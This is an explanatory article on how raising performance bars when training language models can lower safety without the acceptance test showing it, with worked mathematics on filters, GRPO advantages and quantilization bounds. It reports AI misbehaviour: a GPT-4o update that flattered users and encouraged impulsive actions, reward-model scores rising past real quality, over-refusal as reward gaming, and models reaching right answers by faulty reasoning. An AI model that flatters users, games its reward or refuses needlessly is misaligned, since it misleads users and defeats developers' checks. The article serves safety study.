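# Rising acceptance bars in AI training and their effect on safety

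## What an acceptance bar is and how it can move

An acceptance bar is the score that an output or a model must reach before a developer keeps it, trains on it or releases it. Developers often use such bars when training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer has a model write many answers, trains it further on the ones that score well, and compares the new version with the old before releasing it. As the model improves, nearly all its outputs pass a bar that used to separate good work from bad, so the developer raises the bar. The score usually measures performance, such as whether solutions are correct, code works or people like the replies. Safety includes other things, such as refusing to help with a crime or not flattering a user into a bad decision, and developers may measure it separately, in part or not at all. Raising the bar on performance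 could therefore lower safety while every recorded score goes up. Finding out whether this happens, and how to detect it, requires both mathematics and experiments.

### How models learn from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training changes the policy by changing the numbers inside the model. Developers save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*.

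The simplest way to improve a model with scores is to filter its own outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling. As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the starting checkpoint writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and the developer trains the checkpoint to imitate the best ones. The new model can then write the next batch. What it learns depends on which answers the filter accepts. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe filters that keep answers with a correct final result, filters that keep answers consistent with written safety principles, and loops in which the model judges its own work. They warn that a model that both writes and judges answers may amplify its own biases.

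Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, training makes the choices that earned reward more likely. For a language model, the prompt replaces the temperature reading and a complete answer replaces the heater setting. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

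A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can check whether a reply is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number. Finally they run reinforcement learning on that number. The usual reward model rests on a formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

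$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of one point means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and training hard against a proxy can keep raising its score after real quality has stopped improving. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. They measure this movement with *KL divergence*, in units called nats. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one almost never did. If a model used to choose between two answers with equal probability and now chooses one nine times in ten, it has moved about 0.37 nats.

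### Filters, gates, and fixed or moving marks

In AI training, an *output filter* selects the individual answers a model learns from, so raising the bar changes what the model becomes. A teacher does something similar by choosing the best essays for the class to study. A *model gate* applies the bar to a whole model, and raising it doesn't change the candidate, only whether it replaces the current model. A driving test is this kind of bar, since it determines whether a person may go on the road.

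Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a gate for accepting changes to a system. A proposer generates a candidate, the developer scores the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of tasks, and a "greedy" gate accepts the candidate whenever its score is higher. Their candidates differ in prompts, memory and tools but share the same underlying language model, though the rule would work equally well for retrained models. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a stricter gate, which accepts a change only on a verified gain, never on a tie. The component that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.

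The driving test also has a fixed pass mark, which earlier candidates' results don't affect. This makes it an *absolute bar*. A runner trying to beat a personal best faces a *relative bar*, which moves every time the runner succeeds. One release process can contain both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes safety evaluations that can block a launch if a model misses the company's "safety bar", and trials with a small number of users, whose side-by-side preferences count towards the decision.

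Output filters can also use a fixed or a relative bar. A developer can keep every answer that scores above 0.8, or can compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a relative bar. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an answer that scores 0.6 more likely if the group averages 0.5 and less likely if it averages 0.7. The bar therefore rises automatically as the model improves.

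Even an absolute bar can move unintentionally when a developer retrains the reward model. The preference formula above depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged. A threshold of 0.8 on one reward model therefore has no particular meaning on another.

### How a bar rises

The most direct way to move an acceptance bar is to raise it on a schedule. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on the models' own output, keeping only samples that met a minimum reward, which rose in steps from 0.7 towards 0.99.

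A bar also rises when candidates are compared with the current model and that model improves. Each accepted candidate becomes the model the next one must beat, so the required level goes up even though the rule stays the same. The level can also go down, because a finite test is noisy and a worse candidate sometimes scores higher. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, an average of 46% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted were inferior, so a model can gradually get worse even though each update passed the test.

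Making tasks harder raises the bar even if the pass mark stays the same. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers. In the sorting program, once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the hardest level in use, the maximum level goes up by one and the lists get longer. The easiest levels eventually drop out. The pass mark stays at 90%, but reaching it takes more ability. Some schemes can also make tasks easier. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), difficulty rises after a training round whose average reward is above an upper threshold and falls after one whose average is below a lower threshold.

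The bar can also rise when the judge becomes stricter. For open-ended work, developers often have a second language model score answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe a system that rewrites the rubric during training. The system raises the standard when the existing criteria look too easy and stored records confirm that the model has mastered them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives an example of a changing rubric for a problem about a rectangle. At step 50 of training, the criteria mostly concerned the outcome. By step 350, they named particular intermediate equations, including the area formula, $A = 24x - x^2$, so an answer that earned full marks under the earlier criteria might not under the later ones.

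When the bar rises because the judge has become harsher, scores from different dates are hard to compare, since a better model may still score lower. Measuring how safety has changed requires a safety test that stays the same while the performance bar moves.

### Safety margins and hidden losses

Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. This is the *safety floor*, the lowest measured safety the developer will accept. One candidate refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and a second refuses 95.2%, so both pass. The *safety margin*, the distance between a model's actual safety and the floor, is 4.9 percentage points for the first and 0.2 for the second. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the first answers 10 and the second answers 480. If the developer replaced the first model with the second, users would get 48 times as many harmful answers from the same requests,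 even though both models passed.

A thin margin is also hard to measure. On a test of 1,000 requests, a refusal rate of 95.2% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, more than three times the margin, so chance could easily decide whether the model passes. Refusal is also only a proxy for safety, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Wu and colleagues list over-refusal among the signs that a model is gaming its reward.

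A *hidden tradeoff* is a loss of safety that a rising performance bar causes and that the acceptance test does not detect. A loss can stay hidden simply because no one measures the property. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in the trial had liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The episode is good evidence that a loss can get past a well-staffed release process. It is much weaker evidence that rising bars cause such losses, because OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to changes in the mix of rewards. Those changes,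 which included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check.

A loss can also stay hidden when the developer does measure the property but the measure is *saturated*, meaning that everything already gets full marks. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion used in training rewards can no longer separate good answers from bad once every sampled answer satisfies it. *RARE* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, tracked this by counting the original criteria that had given all eight sampled scripts full credit at least once. The count rose throughout training, and faster late in training. These criteria measure quality, but a safety test can saturate in the same way. If every checkpoint refuses all 200 crude requests in a test, the result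 is 100% each time, however the model's handling of subtler requests has changed.

An average can also hide a loss. A results table in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* gives one reward model an average of 86.4 over six categories, with scores ranging from 67.8 for following precise instructions to 99.2 for staying on topic. Its safety score is 97.3. If that score fell by 18 points, the average would fall by only three, and gains of 4.5 points in each of the four categories with room to improve that much would bring the average back to 86.4. A gate that checked only the average would then accept the new version as no worse than the old.

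### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about rising bars may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that safety falls during training. A researcher can support it just by giving an early and a late checkpoint the same safety test and finding that the late one does worse. This result doesn't establish the cause, because further training of any sort might have weakened the model's refusals.

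To support the stronger claim that training for performance causes safety to fall, researchers need a comparison run with the same starting point and the same amount of training, but without the selection for performance. Lambert suggests such a control in a set of exercises on rejection sampling, where one copy of a model trains on the answers that a reward model ranks highest and another copy trains on answers picked at random. The exercise measures accuracy in mathematics. If a safety test were added, a drop only in the model trained on top-ranked answers would suggest that the selection caused it, while an equal drop in both would suggest that the extra training did.

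The strongest claim is that safety falls because the bar rose. Testing it requires two runs that both select for performance and differ only in whether the bar rises or stays fixed. Without that comparison, a developer might lower the bar to recover safety, then find that performance training has the same effect at any bar. One experiment in *RARE* comes close to this design. At three points in training, it split a run into two branches from the same checkpoint and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the original rubric and the other with a revised one. Script quality was higher under the revised rubric each time. Testing the safety of two such branches would bear directly on the strongest claim, provided that the revised rubric was stricter about the same qualities. If it also added new qualities, those could account for a difference in safety rather than the higher bar.

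## How training algorithms raise the bar on outputs

When the bar follows a written schedule, researchers can test for harm by holding the bar fixed and comparing the results. This is harder when the bar depends on the model's own answers, because it moves whenever training improves them.

### Thresholds on a schedule

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) (Gulcehre et al., 2023) is an early and clear example of raising the bar on a schedule. It starts with a model trained on human translations. In the *Grow* step, the model generates many translations of each sentence in its training set (100 per sentence in the German-to-English experiments), and a reward model scores each one between 0 and 1. In the *Improve* step, a filter keeps only translations that score above a threshold, and the model trains on them. The Improve step then repeats on the same pool with a higher threshold. The full schedule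 was 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.0 meant using every translation. Shorter runs skipped the lowest values. After several Improve steps, another Grow step can produce a fresh pool from the improved model.

Because the pool stays the same, each rise in the threshold can only remove the worst of the translations that survived the previous one. Suppose a pool held ten translations, with scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.58, 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96:

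| Threshold | Translations kept | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0 | none left |

As the threshold rises, the remaining examples get better but fewer. A model that learned to reproduce the five examples that pass at 0.7 would average 0.84 instead of 0.69, which is why Gulcehre and colleagues set the first filtering threshold above the model's current average. But language models quickly overfit small datasets, memorising the examples without learning anything more general. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore trained more gently at each Improve step and kept human translations in the training data so that the model wouldn't drift too far.

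A single threshold can also eliminate a hard sentence if none of its translations scores high enough. Gulcehre and colleagues tried giving each sentence its own threshold, set at a percentile of its translations' scores. Reward rose with the percentile and levelled off after the 90th. The results were similar to those with a single threshold.

On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, the model trained only on human translations earned an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding its own unfiltered translations raised this to 71.9. One Grow step followed by four Improve steps reached 77.8, and two Grow steps with three Improve steps reached 83.1. Filtering the first pool seems to have added about six points, though some of that gain may have come from extra training, because each Improve step added 500,000 updates. These four scores aren't enough to separate the effect of raising the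 threshold from the effect of training for just as long at a fixed one.

Human raters ranked the ReST variants differently from the reward model. They saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the baseline and one from a ReST model, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the baseline, but the raters' scores favoured a single Grow step, even though reward kept rising with a second. The last 5.3 points of reward on IWSLT therefore seem to come more from optimising the proxy than from translating better.

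Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the translations became less like those it was trained on. It already had weaknesses, such as sometimes scoring a translation higher when the researchers repeated the sentence. They suggested retraining the model on fresh human ratings between Grow steps.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did more damage than a rising threshold. A model trained with PPO on a similar amount of data earned a reward of only 71.6, and its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly eight points, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues measured translation quality but not safety, so their results don't show whether selecting for one trait weakens another.

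### Keeping a fixed share of answers

A developer can raise the bar without a schedule by always keeping the same share of answers. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had a model write K answers to each prompt, trained it on the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the reward stopped rising. With K set to 8, the filter always accepts one answer in eight, but the score an answer needs to be accepted rises as the model improves.

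Suppose the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of eight answers will score about 1.7 on average. If training raises the average to 2.0 with the same spread, the best of eight will score about 2.7, and an answer scoring 1.7 will be worse than a typical one. Dong and colleagues saw the best-of-eight score rise along with the model's ordinary score during training.

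Unlike a fixed threshold, ranking selects the same answers if every score shifts by the same amount. It also always accepts at least one answer. If all eight answers to a prompt are bad, ReST with a high threshold discards them all, while RAFT trains the model on the least bad one.

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two replies. The model's average reward rose from 0.77 before training to 2.18 with K at 8, 2.25 with K at 16 and 2.33 with K at 32. The returns diminish because the upper bound on the gap between the best of K answers and the average grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K. Raising K from 8 to 32 quadruples the number of answers but increases that bound by only 29%.

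The stricter filter did little visible harm. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose by the same amount, from 3.78 to 3.95, at all three values of K. Measures of variety in the wording also differed little across those values. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, human judges preferred the model trained with K at 32 on 40 prompts and the one trained with K at 8 on 24, with 36 ties.

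This is useful evidence against the idea that a stricter bar always damages whatever it doesn't measure, since the runs differed mainly in how strict the filter was. It is limited as evidence about safety because the acceptance ratio stayed constant within each run. The reward also combined harmlessness with helpfulness, and the main results include no separate score for harmlessness.

### When an answer is only right or wrong

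Raising a threshold makes a difference only if scores come in degrees. If a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.99 accept the same solutions. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Beyond Human Data* about ReST-EM, their variant of ReST. They had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 coding problems, kept the correct ones, trained the models on them and repeated the process.

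ReST-EM also restarts from the original base model in every round, whereas ReST continues training the latest version. Singh and colleagues found that restarting worked about as well on the training task and much better on other tasks. Later rounds helped less than the first couple, possibly because the models were overfitting the small set of problems.

ReST-EM repeatedly selects for performance but never changes its standard for accepting a solution, which makes it useful for separating the effects of repeated selection from those of a rising threshold. If a model trained this way became less safe over several rounds, a rising acceptance threshold could not be the reason.

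A fixed standard can still accept bad solutions, because a solution may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues gave the model the correct answer in advance to help it with difficult problems. The model then produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer would accept all of them.

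### Measuring against past performance

Reinforcement learning, unlike a filter, can use the distance between a result and the bar, so a bad failure counts for more than a near miss.

Nath, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *SIBRE*, rewarded a program for improving on its own record. At the end of each attempt at a task, the program receives its total score, $G$, minus a threshold, $\rho$. The threshold then moves part of the way towards that score:

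$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \beta(G - \rho)$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the threshold moves. Suppose the threshold starts at 0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the program scores 10 every time. Its final reward is 10 on the first attempt, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. After 20 attempts the threshold is about 8.8, so the same score earns a final reward of only 1.2. If the program's score then dropped to 5, its final reward would be −3.8, and the threshold would start to fall.

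Nath and colleagues proved that the threshold moves, on average, towards the best score the program can achieve. The proof assumes that the program learns enough between updates to respond to each new threshold. In their experiments, they updated the threshold after every attempt and still saw faster and steadier learning. They tested only simulated environments, such as grid mazes, a pole-balancing task and Atari games, not language models. The theorem also applies only to the score in the formula and does not cover any other behaviour.

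Nath and colleagues also describe an earlier bin-packing program with a harsher rule. The program received +1 for beating the 75th percentile of its recent rewards and −1 otherwise, so matching its typical recent performance counted as a failure.

### The group average in GRPO

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the model wrote 64 answers to each question. GRPO turns each answer's reward, $r_i$, into an *advantage* relative to its group:

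$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If the standard deviation of a group's scores is 0.2, an answer that scores 0.6 has an advantage of +1 when the group averages 0.4, but −1 once the model has improved and the group averages 0.8.

When rewards are only right or wrong, the advantage depends entirely on the share of correct answers, $p$. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the formulas:

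$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Share of answers correct | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 in 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

While a problem is hard, GRPO strongly reinforces the rare success and barely penalises the usual failure. Once the problem is easy, it strongly penalises the rare failure and barely reinforces the usual success. The exact advantages depend on how a developer calculates the standard deviation. *SPPO* (2026) makes a small correction for group size, which gives one correct answer out of four an advantage of +1.50 instead of +1.73.

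In GRPO, subtracting the group's average mostly makes the updates less noisy. It does not increase the pressure to perform as the average rises, though these numbers might give that impression. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so changing the reward for every possible answer by the same amount does not change the average update.

Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Suppose the model answers one question correctly one time in 16 and another half the time. The division raises the total push towards correct answers on the first question from 23% to 48% of the push on the second.

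GRPO's group average is a gentler rising bar than ReST's threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, ReST discards a translation that scores 0.94 along with one that scores 0.30. In a GRPO group that averages 0.95, training discourages the 0.94 translation slightly and the 0.30 translation strongly.

Penalising bad answers also seems to help. In *DeepSeekMath*, a small model trained with GRPO outperformed one that only imitated its own correct answers. In the same paper, reinforcement learning made a larger model's most common answer more accurate, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of several answers was correct. The training appears to have made the model more likely to give good answers it could already write, without teaching it to solve new problems.

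### Dropping problems the model has mastered

If the answers in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced a filter called *dynamic sampling*. It discards problems for which all 16 of the model's answers are right or all 16 are wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. As the model gets better at a problem, the filter discards it more often. If the model solves a problem 75% of the time, all 16 answers will be right about 1% of the time. This rises to 44% at a success rate of 95%, and to 85% at a success rate of 99%. No threshold changes, but the remaining problems are those the model still sometimes gets wrong.

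The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model and added its improvements one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems, because it also tends to discard the hardest ones. The paper proposes having the model write more answers to hard problems until some are correct.

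*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard problems, dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty for wrong answers more than the reward for right ones. As a result, the model learns to avoid its past mistakes more than it learns to repeat its rare successes. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes 16 answers. A wrong answer has a 46% chance of being in a group where all the others are wrong too, which would give it an advantage of zero. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, which nearly doubles the average penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer is almost never in a group where all the others are right, so its average reward hardly changes.

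*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered progress after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt, so that a poor answer gets a positive advantage for being slightly better than the rest. DAPO's published rule discards whole groups of answers, so this explanation fits only versions that discard individual answers. But any relative bar can reward the best answer in a bad group when scores are not simply pass or fail.

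Some systems remove problems between rounds of training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it solved less than 25% of the time in four attempts, meaning that it failed all four. After each round, they tested the model again on the remaining problems and removed those it solved at least once. The set shrank from 13,658 problems in the first round to 8,723 in the fifth. The researchers used the same 25% threshold throughout to keep the method simple.

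Four attempts are a weak test of mastery, because a model that solves a problem only 20% of the time still has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, after which the problem leaves the set for good. DeepSearch averaged 62.95% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.70% for its starting model. That gain can't be credited to the difficulty filter alone, because DeepSearch also added a tree search that looked for solutions step by step.

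*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) combined the two approaches for training on coding tasks. Before each round, it discards problems whose rewards have a standard deviation below a fixed threshold. With right-or-wrong rewards, a threshold of 0.3 would remove any problem the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. For problems with at least one high-scoring solution, the model also writes new endings to the opening lines of the best one, and GRPO compares those endings with each other. An accepted solution therefore supplies only a starting point, whereas the original ReST trained the model to copy whole solutions that passed the filter.

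A developer can also combine GRPO's moving average with a fixed bar on a different trait. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to stop models from writing out more reasoning after they had settled on an answer. They trained a small classifier to detect this padding and then froze it. During GRPO training, an answer with too high a padding score received no reward, even if it was correct. The cut-off stayed at 0.2 for coding and 0.5 for other tasks throughout training. On 131 held-out coding problems, the share of answers flagged as padded fell from 27% with ordinary GRPO to 8%. At the end of training, the model trained with the cut-off solved 24 of the problems and the ordinary one solved 28, a difference small enough to be chance.

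## Why a higher bar can lower safety, and when it cannot

Few of these experiments measured safety, but some effects of a higher bar follow from arithmetic alone. For both model gates and output filters, the effect on safety depends on how performance and safety vary together before anyone raises the bar.

### The best safety available at a given performance

Suppose a developer could list every model it is able to train, with a performance score $P$ and a safety score $S$ for each. A gate at $t$ leaves only the models that score at least $t$ on performance. The safest of these has a safety score of

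$$S^*(t) = \max\{S : P \ge t\}$$

Any model that passes a bar of 0.8 also passes a bar of 0.5, so raising the bar can remove models from the group that passes but cannot add any. $S^*(t)$ therefore stays level or falls as $t$ rises. This holds as long as the list of possible models and the two tests stay the same.

How fast it falls depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that cannot gain performance without losing safety, or the reverse. Suppose this frontier is a quarter circle, $P^2 + S^2 = 1$, and the safety floor is 0.5. The best available safety is then $\sqrt{1 - t^2}$:

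| Performance bar | Best available safety | Safety margin | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.366 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.100 | Yes |
| 0.866 | 0.500 | 0 | Yes |

A developer who recorded only whether each model met the floor would see three passes and miss that the margin had disappeared. Safety also falls faster as performance rises. Raising performance from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers safety by 0.27, and raising it by another 0.066 lowers safety by a further 0.10. At a bar of 0.9, no model meets both requirements.

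A model inside the frontier can meet a higher bar without becoming less safe. For example, one that scores 0.5 on both tests could move to 0.8 on performance and 0.6 on safety. There is good evidence that real models often lie inside the frontier. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of teaching reasoning models to be safer. Retraining the whole model made it safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead, made it about as safe and kept most of its reasoning ability, so the fully retrained models had lost performance unnecessarily. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports gains in reasoning with no loss of safety when the training tasks have checkable answers.

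*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) uses a local test for whether a model has room to improve. For each objective, the developer calculates which small change to the model's parameters would improve it fastest. If these changes cancel out under some weighting, no small step improves every objective, and the model is at a *Pareto stationary point*. Every model on the frontier meets this condition, but a model inside the frontier can meet it too, because a larger change might still improve every objective.

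*SAHOO* (2026) tracks the ratio of a system's gain in quality to its cumulative drift, which the paper treats as a loss of alignment. A falling ratio means that the system drifts more for each unit of quality it gains. This could mean that the system is nearing the frontier, but a training method that causes unnecessary drift would produce the same pattern.

Better data and methods can also move the frontier outwards. If the frontier became $P^2 + S^2 = 1.44$, the best safety available at a bar of 0.8 would be 0.894, which is higher than the best available at a bar of 0.5 on the old frontier. Successive models can therefore get safer while the bar rises, even if each would have been safer still with a lower bar.

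### How a filter changes average safety

To see how an output filter affects safety, measure each output's performance and safety in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the two are *jointly normal*, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes how average safety varies with performance. The slope of that line is the correlation, $r$. An output's safety is then $rP$ plus a remainder that averages zero and has nothing to do with performance. Because the filter selects only on performance, the remainder still averages zero among accepted outputs, which gives

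$$E[S \mid P \ge t] = r\,\lambda(t), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{1 - \Phi(t)}$$

Here $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at the bar and $1 - \Phi(t)$ is the share of outputs above it. Their ratio, $\lambda(t)$, is the *inverse Mills ratio*, which equals the average performance of the accepted outputs.

| Bar | Share accepted | Average performance | Average safety if $r = -0.3$ | Average safety if $r = 0.3$ |
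|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.46 | +0.46 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | −0.71 | +0.71 |

A fairly weak negative correlation can greatly reduce safety under a strict filter. At a bar of 2, only about 23% of the accepted outputs are safer than the original average, compared with half of all outputs before filtering. With an equally strong positive correlation, the same filter improves safety by the same amount. The correlation might be positive if careless answers tend to be both wrong and harmful, and negative if the judges prefer full answers to requests that the model should refuse.

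The direction of the effect doesn't depend on bell curves. The *Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

For an output filter, $z$ is an output's safety, and $w$ is 1 if the filter accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the effect of selection. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are safe, and the filter accepts 20, of which 16 are safe. The covariance is −0.02 and the average of $w$ is 0.2, so selection lowers the safe share by 0.1, from 90% to 80%. The second term is the difference in safety between the accepted outputs and what the model writes after training on them. This term could be negative even if every accepted output were perfectly safe. The equation splits the change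 in safety into these two terms but cannot predict either one.

In the jointly normal case, the correlation between performance and safety is the same at every level of performance. In real data, safety might improve with performance among poor outputs and decline with it among excellent ones, so a correlation across all outputs can be misleading. Raising the bar lowers the average safety of accepted outputs exactly when the newly rejected outputs are safer, on average, than those still accepted. A developer can check this before raising the bar by running the same safety test on both groups.

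### The worst case

Even if average safety holds up, a filter can concentrate rare but serious failures. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all outputs is unsafe and the filter accepts a fraction $q$. At worst, every unsafe output passes, so

$$\text{unsafe share of accepted outputs} \le \frac{p}{q}$$

If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and the filter accepts 2%, then out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe and the filter accepts 2,000. At most 5% of the accepted outputs can therefore be unsafe. This limit rises to 20% if the filter accepts only 0.5%, and to 100% if it accepts 0.1%, at which point it guarantees nothing. The limit requires no assumption about correlation or bell curves. It describes the worst case, and the filter may actually do no damage.

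The bound comes from work on *quantilization*, Jessica Taylor's proposal that AI systems choose at random from the best fraction of possible actions instead of always taking the top one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that choosing from the top 10% causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the original distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that shrinking this fraction can seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

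Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds when the unscored part of an outcome can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be very good, large benefits may cancel out large harms in the original average, and a filter might then discard the benefits and keep the harms.

Carey also tested the idea in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving without falling. A robot trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. One trained to imitate the top 1% of human demonstrations did substantially better than one trained to imitate them all. In the other two tasks, the selective imitators did somewhat worse than those that imitated every demonstration, but better than the systems that maximised the score. A strict filter can therefore improve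 real performance even when the score is flawed, though not reliably.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several rounds. If a model learns to reproduce the accepted outputs exactly and the developer filters again, the bound becomes $p/q^2$. A filter that accepts half of the outputs would allow an unsafe share of 0.1% to grow to 0.2% after one round and about 3.2% after five. A filter that accepts 2% gives no guarantee after two rounds. To keep the bound useful, a developer would have to measure the unsafe share again before each round.

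Filtering also moves the output distribution by an exact amount. If the model originally writes output $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the filtered distribution gives it probability $D(a)/q$ if it passes and zero if it fails. Each accepted output becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so the KL divergence is

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} \frac{D(a)}{q} \log \frac{D(a)/q}{D(a)} = -\log q$$

The last step works because the filtered probabilities add up to one. A filter that accepts half of all outputs moves the distribution by 0.69 nats, and one that accepts 2% moves it by 3.9 nats. The formula assumes that the filter always makes the same decision about the same output.

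This distance doesn't depend on what the filter selects. Filters for polite answers and for rude ones would each move the distribution by 3.9 nats if they accepted 2% of answers. But the distance can limit the effect on safety. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that if rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the policy by $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If safety also follows a bell curve, the same inequality limits how far its average can fall, to 2.8 standard deviations for a 2% filter.

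No such limit holds when harm is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the average of a heavy-tailed quantity can rise by any amount while the KL divergence from the original distribution stays close to zero, because an extremely harmful output only has to become slightly more common. A filter gives better protection than a limit on KL divergence because it caps the increase in each output's probability. A filter that accepts 2% of outputs can multiply the expected harm by at most 50, however severe the worst cases are.

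### When the score is only a proxy

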